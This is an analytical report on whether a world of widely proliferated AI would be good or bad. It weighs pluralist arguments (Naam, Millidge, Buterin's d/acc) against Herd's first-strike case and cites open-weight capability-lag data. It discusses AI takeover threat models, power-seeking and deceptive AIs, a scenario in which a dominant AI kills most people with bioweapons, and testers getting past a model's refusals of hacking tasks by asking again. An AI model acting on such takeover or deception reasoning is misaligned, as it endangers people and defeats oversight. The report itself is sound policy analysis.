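# A decentralised world of widely spread AI: good, bad or merely messy?

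## What a post-proliferation world is

A post-proliferation world is one in which so many parties hold powerful artificial intelligence that nobody, whether a state, a firm or a machine, can recall or confine it any longer. Its holders include governments, companies, criminal groups, hobbyists and perhaps AI systems acting on their own account. The idea belongs to the debate about the long-run future of AI, which has mostly dealt with worlds that have one ruler: a benevolent system that ends scarcity, a hostile one that ends humanity, or a person who uses such a system to seize power.

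In one informal sketch of a post-proliferation world, from September 2025, progress slows a little, so general AI (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) does not arrive before the 2030s. Meanwhile, systems just short of it spread around the world, along with the chips that run them and the knowledge of how to build them, and the eventual breakthrough does not stay secret. By the middle or late 2030s, general AI is everywhere, much as Bitcoin is. Governments and activists first try to hold it back with bans, treaties and pressure on companies, the way governments held back nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons were hard to build and spread slowly, and neither is true of AI. Once people and autonomous systems are launching attacks every day, societies stop trying to prevent every attack and focus on surviving them, by keeping backups of anything essential and adapting quickly.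 The result is a patchwork of human and AI societies, full of treachery but also fairly free of central control, which the sketch describes as more a mess than a utopia or a dystopia.

The comparison with Bitcoin holds only in part. Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on a computer network no one owns. As *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) explains, no central authority processes the payments, so to halt them a government would have to gain control of most of the computers in the network. A published AI model likewise has no off switch, and in one respect it is harder to suppress than Bitcoin, because its copies do not need one another and a single surviving copy is enough to start again. However, a large model does nothing until someone runs it on expensive chips that use a lot of electricity, and those chips are much easier to find than copies of the model.

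### Number, independence, values and recall

People discussing decentralised AI tend to conflate four things that can vary separately: how many parties hold the technology, how independent they are of one another, how far their values differ, and whether anyone can undo the spread.

A multipolar world has several centres of power of roughly comparable strength. Two superpowers with one national AI project each would make the world multipolar but not post-proliferation, because the two governments could still agree to restrict access to their systems. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a scale that runs from a single dominant system, through a few national projects or a broad array of companies and non-profits, to a diverse network of AI agents, people and hybrids of the two that cooperate under shared protocols and norms.

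A world with many AIs can still have few independent decision-makers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if there are only one to five AI companies, and each runs a million copies of its one to three smartest systems, then about ten minds get to decide almost everything. Something similar could happen if a million people download the same model, because their copies will tend to make the same mistakes and share the same biases until the owners alter them.

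Values matter because philosophers define the opposite of a plural world, a singleton, broadly. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, as would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at practically every intellectual task) that nothing else could threaten. A singleton could still contain an enormous variety of people and machines with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

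Bostrom counts even a world with no ruler as a singleton if all its advanced cultures accept fundamentally the same values. A moral code could have the same effect if it required its followers to favour one another, so that everyone else would benefit from joining. A future with billions of independent holders of AI is therefore not plural if they all want the same thing. Whether it is plural depends on whether anyone, or any agreement among them all, can overrule the rest. Variety in daily life does not show that a future is plural, because a mild singleton could allow a great deal of it.

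Whether anyone can undo the spread depends on who has the weights. An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer produces by training the model on data. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. This difference is central to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A closed developer can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, bar users and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Models can also spread through theft. According to Kokotajlo, security experts at major AI laboratories assume that Chinese state spies could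 take what they really wanted.

### A few rivals or a whole population

Worlds with many AIs come in two forms. In an oligopoly, a small number of distinct AIs compete and bargain. Each can identify the others, and a move by any one of them changes the situation of all, so the natural way to analyse such a world is game theory, the study of strategic choice among identifiable players. In what one writer calls a "fully diluted" world, there are so many AIs that hardly any single one matters. Prices and selection determine the outcome there, rather than anyone's decision. The systems that earn more or copy themselves faster become more numerous, and in the extreme case they multiply until they have used up all the energy within reach. Economics and evolutionary theory describe that world better than game theory does.

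There is no sharp line between the two forms, but an argument that works for one can fail for the other. Deterrence requires an opponent one can identify and retaliate against. Five powers can police a treaty by watching each other, but a treaty among five billion holders of AI needs something like a police force, and a police force strong enough for the job is a step towards a singleton. The patchwork in the 2025 sketch is closer to the diluted form, though it doesn't rule out a few holders being far more powerful than the rest.

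Either form might also be temporary. That depends largely on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. If the loop runs fast and the leader gets through many rounds before its rivals catch up, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to defeat all rivals together. The period with many powers would then end. If the loop runs slowly, or each round yields less than the last, rivals stay within reach of one another and the arrangement could persist. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

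Whether a world of many powers is an interlude or a lasting order makes a large difference to the value of the world. An interlude matters chiefly for its effects on the people who live through it and on who ends up dominant. A lasting order of many powers, which is a plural future in the full sense, shapes everything that comes after, including how resources beyond Earth are used.

### Whom the AIs would serve

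The spread of AI also changes what successful alignment would achieve. An aligned AI system pursues what it should, but this can mean two things. An intent-aligned system does what its user wants, while a value-aligned system acts on good values and would refuse to help a user poison a city's water.

If the world contains one intent-aligned superintelligence, the outcome depends on who gives it orders. With a billion of them, people's aims would stay about as mixed as they are now, but everyone, including people who want to kill, would have far more capable help. Value alignment would screen out the worst uses, but it may not last if someone can alter the model. AISI points out that a person who has a model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, because they got past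 its occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again. So a post-proliferation world would very probably contain some systems that serve malicious people, and perhaps some that serve nobody, even if the more careful developers had aligned their own systems well.

### How far off it is in late 2026

One measure of the distance is the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match what only closed models could do before. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026)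 more recently counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo was 177.

Open models' lag behind closed ones looks longer in hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also warned that two closed models had made unusually large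 jumps in April 2026, which open models might or might not repeat.

Later results suggest that open-weight models still trailed the closed frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. In joint tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

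All of these numbers are uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap measured at four months might really be seven or eight. Private tests could also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

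The lag may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, mentions an estimate of nine months. It gives two causes: tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and better defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. On the index it cites, the best closed model scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka found to be 93 days behind, scored 47. The short lag and the wide gap in scores can both be right, because a lag in days measures how long ago closed models had the ability that open models have now. If the closed models improved suddenly and recently, the open ones can be far behind in ability after only a short time.

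Still, a delay of three to nine months is short, and what open models can already do is useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (work that a model carries out over many steps on its own) behind the rapid revenue growth of Anthropic, a closed developer. Such models cost little to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with a closed model, and estimated that the same amount of work would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

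### Access and control

Most of the spread so far has been in access to AI. A customer of a closed model has access only as long as the developer allows it. Someone who downloads open weights also controls a copy, which nobody else can withdraw, change or monitor. But only those who can train next year's model control what it will be like.

Few developers can train an advanced AI model. Researchers usually measure the effort by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of January 2026, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Its figures for two closed models of mid-2025, which it marks as speculative, are about 7 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, or roughly 11 and 86 times as many. Yet all three score nearly the same on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5 also scores 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, though it took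 little more than a quarter of the computation. Reaching a level that others have already reached seems to take far less computation than getting there first, because methods improve and latecomers can learn from the leader's outputs.

Two opposite descriptions of AI can be true at once. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) calls them the "Big Compute" and "Proliferation" paradigms. Under Big Compute, the most capable models need huge data centres, so there are few developers and a government can find them all. Under Proliferation, models become smaller, easier to hide, easier to extend with added tools, trainable on scattered machines, and open. The paper cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. That would make each level affordable to ordinary people in turn, but it would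 not help them lead the development of the most capable models, whose costs keep rising.

Power may in fact be concentrating at the frontier of AI development. *All Watched Over* (2026) points to ever larger AI systems in ever larger data centres, and raises the possibility that the few parties able to afford them will capture all the economic value they generate. The essay cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's description of general AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself rules that country. Open-weight AI is also less independent than it looks. A few companies, many of them Chinese, produce the strongest open-weight models and could stop publishing them. Many observers believe these companies owe part of their progress to distilling closed models, though several of them deny it. If the observers are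 right, the companies' pace depends on the closed models they learn from.

The world of late 2026 is already a post-proliferation world for the models of some months ago, which nobody can recall, but not for the newest ones. This could remain true for a long time. The world could even become a singleton in which everybody owns a powerful AI but one party owns a much more powerful one.

### How good, as distinct from how likely

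This report is about how good a post-proliferation world would be, for those who live in it and for the future that grows out of it. Much of what people write about the spread of AI concerns whether it will happen and how to slow it. How likely such a world is and how good it would be are separate questions, since someone may think it improbable and still worth working for. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and there is no reason to expect less variety among worlds without one.

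In the 2025 sketch, extinction is the most probable result of proliferation, and the patchwork is something that might exist if people survived. Judging the patchwork alone therefore means judging only the lucky case. Anyone deciding whether to let AI spread has to consider the unlucky cases too. Two people who agree about what life in the patchwork would be like can still disagree about that decision if they differ on how long the patchwork would last or whether it would come about at all.

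## The case that it would be good

Few people who want AI to spread widely think the result would be comfortable. Most argue that a plural future would be freer and safer than a singleton, which is what they expect if AI does not spread. These pluralists rely on four main arguments. One is about tyranny, and the other three are about what happens when some AI systems have bad aims or simply fail. Because all four compare a plural world with a singleton, none shows that it would be better than a world in which nobody builds such powerful AI.

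### Against tyranny

The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam contrasts two visions of a safe future. In one, the most trustworthy people happen to finish first and build a single superintelligence so well that it is inherently safe. In the other, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from the resilience of many systems that check one another. He argues for the second, roughly as follows.

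1. Concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, while plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most for their people's freedom and well-being.
2. The fear of runaway AI, which is the main honest reason for wanting a singleton, rests on thought experiments and unproven assumptions.
3. Anyone who would accept a danger with a long record in order to avoid a hypothetical one bears the burden of proof, and needs extremely strong evidence.
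4. Nobody has produced such evidence, so people should favour the plural world.

Naam expects accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects, and he compares the mess to that of democracy. He thinks the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone all caused similar trouble and still improved life on balance.

The historical premise is sound, but it applies only loosely to the choice about AI. The plural societies that have done well are mostly democracies, which divide power under a common law and keep the heaviest weapons out of private hands. Their success is good evidence for dividing power among institutions, but much weaker evidence for giving everyone a share of something that might work as a weapon. The record of dictatorships is also weak evidence about a milder singleton, such as a democratic world republic. On the other hand, every dictatorship so far has ruled only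 part of the world. A worldwide one would have no foreign rivals to defeat it, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee, so it may be worse than the historical record suggests.

The burden-of-proof step is harder to defend. Criminal courts put the burden on one side because jailing an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. A choice between two dangerous futures has no such default, and should depend on how likely each danger is and how bad it would be. Suppose, for illustration, that a singleton has a 50% chance of becoming a tyranny, and that a tyranny would be a tenth as bad as extinction. The expected loss from tyranny is then 5% of the loss from extinction. Spreading AI would be the worse choice if it raised the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points, and someone could reasonably believe that it would on evidence far short of "extremely strong".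 If the tyranny could make itself permanent and was 80% as bad as extinction, the threshold would rise to 40 points. So the argument depends more on whether an AI-backed tyranny would ever end than on who bears the burden of proof.

The fact that no technology has yet caused human extinction is also poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to record it if one had. And none of the earlier technologies could pursue its own aims.

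The presumption against central control still has some merit. Those who hold power have an interest in exaggerating the danger of sharing it, and *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) gives an example. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could circulate useful books but could also spread serious evils, and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Martin Luther later used them to spread his ninety-five theses across Germany. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, agrees with the observation that people from such countries tend to fear the concentration of power more than its spread.

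He has also said he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a "material extinction risk". This standard is more reasonable than the one in his essay, because a material risk can be well below a certainty, so applying it comes close to weighing one danger against the other. Taken literally, though, it covers only a model that acts by itself and leaves out people who use models to kill.

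A reader commenting under the essay argued that every country and organisation that can develop AI for its own purposes will do so, and that diversity is not automatically good, giving the example of "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Naam answers in the 2026 interview that AI belongs with information technologies like the press and the phone, not with warheads. AI and warheads do differ, because a warhead protects its owner from other warheads only through the threat of revenge, whereas an AI that finds a flaw in a program can help its owner repair it. But the classification doesn't settle much, because a sufficiently capable general system would be useful for both publishing and making weapons. The reader is right that variety has no value in itself here. It makes people safer only if the protective uses of AI outweigh the destructive ones, that is, if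 defence can hold.

The argument against tyranny favours a multipolar world, but it does not require a post-proliferation one if five rival companies are enough to prevent a dictatorship. Naam considers competition among several closed developers much less risky than a single laboratory, with open-weight models adding a further safeguard. Pluralists can reply that the five companies might collude, that one government might seize them all, and that customers have only as much AI as the companies choose to sell them. That is a fair reply, but it concerns the stability of small groups, and the catastrophes of the last century are only indirect evidence about that.

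### Many attempts

The second argument, from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is that alignment has a better chance in a plural world, other things being equal. Millidge himself is undecided about which kind of world would be better. If a single AI is going to control everything, its makers have to align it correctly the first time, because nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. People have solved almost no difficult problem without learning from failures, and where they have, they could rely on mathematical theory far more advanced than anything alignment researchers have. If many AIs have roughly equal power, a flawed one does not decide the future. Researchers can learn from it, and better AIs will probably replace it before long.

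His evidence is the recent history of the field. Almost nobody predicted that AI would take the form of today's language models, and most earlier alignment research does not obviously apply to them. Millidge thinks that if researchers in 2015 had been asked to devise a method for aligning GPT-4 without seeing it or its precursors, they would almost certainly have failed. After a few years of trial and error with earlier systems, developers had techniques that worked reasonably well.

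He also argues that developers can be more careful when no lead is decisive, because a developer that pauses for safety and falls a few months behind loses some market share, whereas in a winner-takes-all race it risks losing the whole future to a rival.

However, only a handful of companies were at the frontier during the history that Millidge describes. They could learn because each model was only somewhat stronger than the last, and none was strong enough to stop people from correcting it. One cautious developer could learn in the same way from a series of weaker systems, up to the point where it built one that nobody could overrule. Conversely, if progress came in one great jump, a thousand holders of the new AI might all face their first and last attempt together. So the argument depends largely on gradual progress. The number of holders matters because having more of them makes any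 one step less likely to be final.

Variety can also help people notice problems. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, points out that the public has repeatedly found faults that developers missed in their own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). She expects that a single organisation would put fewer resources into such testing than a whole ecosystem would, so a deceptive AI could fool it more easily.

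But people can notice a failure without being able to undo it. Once a model's weights are public, a faulty version stays in circulation alongside its successor, and some owners will prefer it because of the fault. Millidge would answer that older systems matter less as better ones appear. That is plausible for an outdated system trying to dominate the world, but less so for one that helps with a task whose difficulty stays fixed, such as making a known poison.

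Millidge himself raises a deeper objection. Even if most AIs start out aligned, those that devote some effort to helping people may lose ground to those that devote everything to growth. Their values may also drift as they learn from one another, and almost any random change would take them further from what people want. In that case later generations would be worse than earlier ones, and repeated attempts would be no advantage.

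### Safety in numbers

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argue that people would have a better chance of surviving with many superintelligent AIs than with one, even if most of them were misaligned. In their example, every AI seeks power and can improve itself, and each has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If many survive, about 10% of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second outcome is probably safer, because people can survive as long as a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned.

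A large population of AIs can make the outcome nearly certain, but whether that outcome is good or bad depends on how large the critical mass is. Take a thousand AIs of equal power, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. On average 100 will be aligned, with a standard deviation of the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 9.5, so in roughly 95 cases out of 100 the number will be between 81 and 119. If people need 5% of the AIs on their side, they are almost certain to have them, but if they need 15%, they are almost certain not to.

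Real AIs would not be independent. Copies of a model share its flaws, and models derived from it largely share them too. If all thousand AIs descend from three model families, there are only three independent draws. The chance that none of the families is aligned is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one is. The table compares the three cases, assuming the families are equal in size.

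| Share of AIs that must be aligned for people to survive | Chance with one AI | Chance with a thousand independent AIs | Chance with three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | almost 100% | 27% |
| 15% | 10% | almost 0% | 27% |
| More than half | 10% | almost 0% | 3% |
| All | 10% | almost 0% | 0.1% |

When people need only a few aligned AIs, many independent AIs are far better than one, and three families are a modest improvement. When people need most of the AIs to be aligned (the second row), a single AI is the best of three bad options. Three families do better there than a thousand independent AIs, because a group of three can beat the average by luck, while a group of a thousand is very unlikely to. The results also depend on the assumed chance that each AI is aligned. If that chance were 60% and people needed half of the AIs to be aligned, a thousand independent AIs would almost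 certainly include enough aligned ones, compared with a 60% chance for a single AI.

Millidge thinks the number of allies people would need depends largely on the offence-defence balance. If attacking is much easier than defending, a single misaligned AI might do immense damage or take over, which puts the world in the bottom row. If defence is at least as strong as attack, a large enough aligned share can contain the rest, much as societies contain their criminals. That comparison is optimistic, because criminals are a small minority in most societies, while misaligned AIs make up 90% of the population in the thought experiment.

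Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give another reason why the necessary share could be small. The misaligned AIs might have different goals, so people could form a coalition with some of them, as small states gain influence through alliances. It isn't obvious, though, what people could offer a superintelligence in return. A comment under Duettmann's post suggests that if two AIs were too strong for people to defeat but were fighting each other, human help could decide which of them wins. This would require a close contest, and people would have influence only while it lasted.

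Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also see a danger that a single ruler would not pose. Many AIs might fight one another inconclusively for a long time, and humanity could become a "civilian casualty". They accept that if such conflict were likely enough, people might do better to gamble once on a single AI. In the thought experiment, that gamble has a 90% chance of ending badly. By a rough calculation, a steady 2% yearly risk of extinction also adds up to 90% in about 114 years. Over the very long run, a population of AIs is safer only if the yearly risk keeps falling. The two philosophers call their preference for many AIs tentative. They also set aside two other ways of keeping people safe: never building power-seeking AIs, and finding reliable ways to detect and disable them.

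### No single point of failure

The last argument is that the world is safer depending on several systems than on one, because any system can fail and the failure of a sole system would affect everyone. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how many AIs will be aligned. Duettmann makes it within a longer comparison, which also lists four dangers of having many centres of power. Many actors could obtain the means to make devastating biological or cyber attacks. Any of them might attempt a takeover. Self-interest could trap them all in arrangements that none of them wants. Finally, the United States might lose a brief opportunity to establish Enlightenment values around the world.

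Her list of risks from a single centre is longer. The centre would be a single point of failure and a tempting target for attack or extortion, and it could lock in values that much of the world rejects. The historical precedents are grim, and large institutions tend to stagnate. The most ruthless people would compete hardest to control the most powerful organisation on Earth. Deceptive AI might fool the centre, and rival states with nuclear weapons might strike before it could take over.

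Duettmann finds the two sets of risks hard to weigh against each other, and rightly doesn't treat the longer list as the greater danger. She concludes only that a world of many centres might be the lesser evil and deserves more study. Some of the risks she lists arise on the way to a singleton, not under one. For example, the risk of a nuclear strike by a frightened rival is a reason not to try to seize supremacy, but it would be gone once a singleton had disarmed everyone.

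Her best illustration comes from computer security. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and it withstood a challenge by DARPA, the American military's research agency. It gives each component access only to the parts of the system it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one gains little. Mathematical proofs confirm that the separation holds. But every component is subject to the kernel. A society that worked this way would have many independent parts and a small common authority that nobody could evade, which comes close to Bostrom's mild singleton with its few background rules. A pluralist could answer that such a limited authority is not a tyranny, particularly if anyone can verify what it does. That may be right, but the arrangement's safety would still come partly from the authority everyone shares.

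Having several centres protects people from failures that stay inside one of them, as when a laboratory's AI stops working or a government turns cruel, but not from failures that can kill people everywhere, as an engineered pandemic might. Each additional centre is another place where a disaster of the second kind could start. The argument for decentralisation therefore needs a way to contain failures, and Vitalik Buterin's programme for doing this is the best known.

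### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a decentralised network for digital money and contracts. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed. He said that people have to deliberately choose technologies that reduce the harm done by other technologies, because the pursuit of profit alone will not produce enough of them. According to *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, Buterin's essay apparently appealed both to people who want faster progress and to people who expect AI to end in disaster.

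The programme is called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and in the expanded version that Bitcoinist reported, the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. In that version, Buterin wrote that the default outcome would not clearly be good and that speeding up good technologies would not be enough, so he also called for legal liability and regulation.

Buterin's fullest argument against a single ruler is *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a dominant AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030. They spread unnoticed until the AI triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they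 are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters.

Buterin sketched what such defences might achieve against an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter. Immediate test results that prompt infected people to isolate might cut it to a third of that, and a modest boost to the immune system might reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these rough guesses give an 18-fold reduction. Buterin thinks a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. He doesn't promise complete defence, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail may be enough to deter an AI that already has a comfortable position to lose.

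Buterin calls this approach to defence "armor the sheep", as opposed to "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting the wolves means watching everybody to stop attackers in advance, which takes a ruler with universal surveillance. A hostile AI could capture that machinery and turn it against people. Filters, secure software and a personal AI that warns its owner of manipulation need no such ruler. However, they work only if local authorities control their own physical security and the leading AI can neither hack all their defences at once nor control what everyone reads and believes.

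Buterin therefore argues that advanced AI capabilities should spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. In his view, defence becomes unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one party gets far ahead of everyone else. Even a well-meant dominant AI would leave humanity without countermeasures if it later went wrong. He still wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he denies that speeding up frontier AI becomes good when done in the open.

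Spreading AI also gives it to attackers, who may be quicker to use it than defenders. An attacker needs a model and a plan, while defenders have to replace old software and refit millions of buildings. Buterin concedes that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timetable and that his case gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. Naam expects attackers to have the advantage in software for a while, though he thinks defenders will eventually have it. Judging how defenders would fare in the meantime requires evidence about particular kinds of attack.

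Buterin's latest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), turns from defences to the ethics of taking the lead. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's label for the view that people who believe their AI company is endangering the world should quit and say so publicly. Alexander opposes it because it would weaken what he calls Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously build the largest lead they can and pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They then use the time gained to make one AI safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up.

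Buterin sees little practical difference between this and the openly nationalist plan to win the race and dominate everyone else. He appeals to an older essay of Alexander's, which recommends methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, such as honest debate rather than violence. Any laboratory that believes itself good can adopt Plan C, whether or not it is right. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his argument that if several laboratories do so, each will see the others' choices as dangerous and an arms race will follow. He also doubts that people outside the winner's country would have any enforceable claim to a share of the gains.

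Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause and regards Plan C as what remains if that fails, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. His serious answer is that if reckless companies are going to race whatever happens, a careful company that gives up its lead hands it to one of them. Pointing out that the world would be better if nobody behaved this way does not help much. Defensive technology is a better reply, because an air filter, for example, works regardless of which company is ahead.

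According to EconoTimes, Buterin's current alternative combines public access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. EconoTimes' earlier report, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), also mentions splitting model weights, presumably so that no single party holds a complete model. Buterin claims only medium confidence in any of this. Zvi is less confident, writing in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative he knows of to letting AIs take charge is either worse or "severely unstable", except not building superintelligence at all.

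The cryptographic part of the programme faced new doubts in late 2026. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that Buterin had argued that cybersecurity favours defenders who do their work properly, because an AI that can prove deep mathematical theorems can also prove that a program is secure. He admitted that "secure" is hard to define, since a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave something out. In October he warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital money and private messages, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*. By early December the American government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum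 computers, as Zvi reported in *AI #197*.

Zvi added that some surprises from AI could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. If a few companies are the first to have an AI that can break a common cipher, they can warn everyone else and allow some time to replace the cipher, but there is no such time if the AI is public from its first day. Buterin's defences would therefore probably work best if defenders got new abilities some months before everybody else, which is roughly what the present lag between closed and open-weight models allows.

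## The case that it would be bad

There are three main reasons to doubt the pluralists' assumption that many holders of powerful AI could coexist for a long time. One holder may attack the rest, some invention may let a few people destroy civilisation, and competition may erode what people value even if nobody attacks anyone. All three apply even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants, so achieving intent alignment would not remove them.

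### The first to attack

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, assumes that developers will learn to build general AI that follows orders. Herd works on alignment, and his argument left him unsure whether to continue.

1. The first general AIs will obey their owners rather than act on good values of their own. Obedience looks easier to build, it makes mistakes easier to correct, and the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole.
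2. Nobody will use the first such AI to stop others from building more, a step that alignment researchers call a "pivotal act". If AI improves gradually, the owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch the whole world for new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and they may not have the nerve to try.
3. General AI therefore spreads, and before long its holders have systems that can improve themselves without human help.
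4. Any holder can then order an AI to hide, build factories that build more factories, and use them to become more intelligent and invent weapons until it can defeat everyone else.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins, and the winner will tend to be ruthless, because a decent person does not begin by ordering a secret robot army.

The result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia. Herd's examples of possible attacks include drone strikes on rival data centres, faked messages that set off a nuclear war, and diverted asteroids.

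He compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody betrayed anyone. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of punishment can deter betrayal. That threat is missing here because the losers of the first round won't be around to punish anyone in a second.

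Herd concedes that the comparison is imperfect. In a true prisoner's dilemma, every holder would want to attack even if all the others were certain to keep the peace, and many people would not. Suppose a holder rates lasting peace at 100 and defeat at 0, and an attack succeeds eight times in ten. A would-be tyrant who rates ruling the world at 200 can expect 160 from attacking, and so attacks even peaceful neighbours. Someone who rates victory at only 30, because of the deaths it would take, can expect 24 and does better to wait, unless the chance that somebody else attacks first is above 76%. So the ruthless tend to attack first, but decent holders may also attack if they are frightened enough, and every new holder with unknown intentions gives them another reason for fear.

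Much of the argument depends on secrecy. One reader pointed out that an AI improving itself might still need a large cluster of commercial chips or extremely precise factories, both of which are hard to hide. Herd replied that he had in mind a later stage, when robots about as capable as human workers are on sale, which he expected within ten years. Another reader asked why only attackers should benefit from factories that multiply, when defenders could build them too. Herd answered that attackers would start sooner, because better people would hesitate to turn the Moon into an arms factory. He also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, since releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it. Defenders could avoid starting late by arming in advance, but then the peaceful holders would be in an arms race too.

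A third reader argued that peaceful owners of AI form a natural coalition against any aggressor, and that it grows as AI spreads. Herd accepted that nuclear deterrence might become stronger with more nuclear powers, since any of them might shoot back. But he thought an AI with its own factories could let its owner win without suffering fatal retaliation, and that such an owner would hardly need allies. He was more hopeful about a proposal to divide the gains from AI so generously that nobody has much reason to fight. He thought it might satisfy a few governments, but not "teenagers and other malcontents", some of whom would attack for no good reason.

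The most damaging comment was that two of Herd's claims conflict. One is that an early pivotal act to stop the spread of AI is too difficult, and the other is that the first attack wins. But an attack that defeats every rival for good is also a pivotal act. If someone ruthless who controls an AI can manage that late, someone careful could presumably manage something similar early. If nobody can, the winner of the first attack won't be able to stop someone else from building a new AI and taking over in turn, so the victory achieves little.

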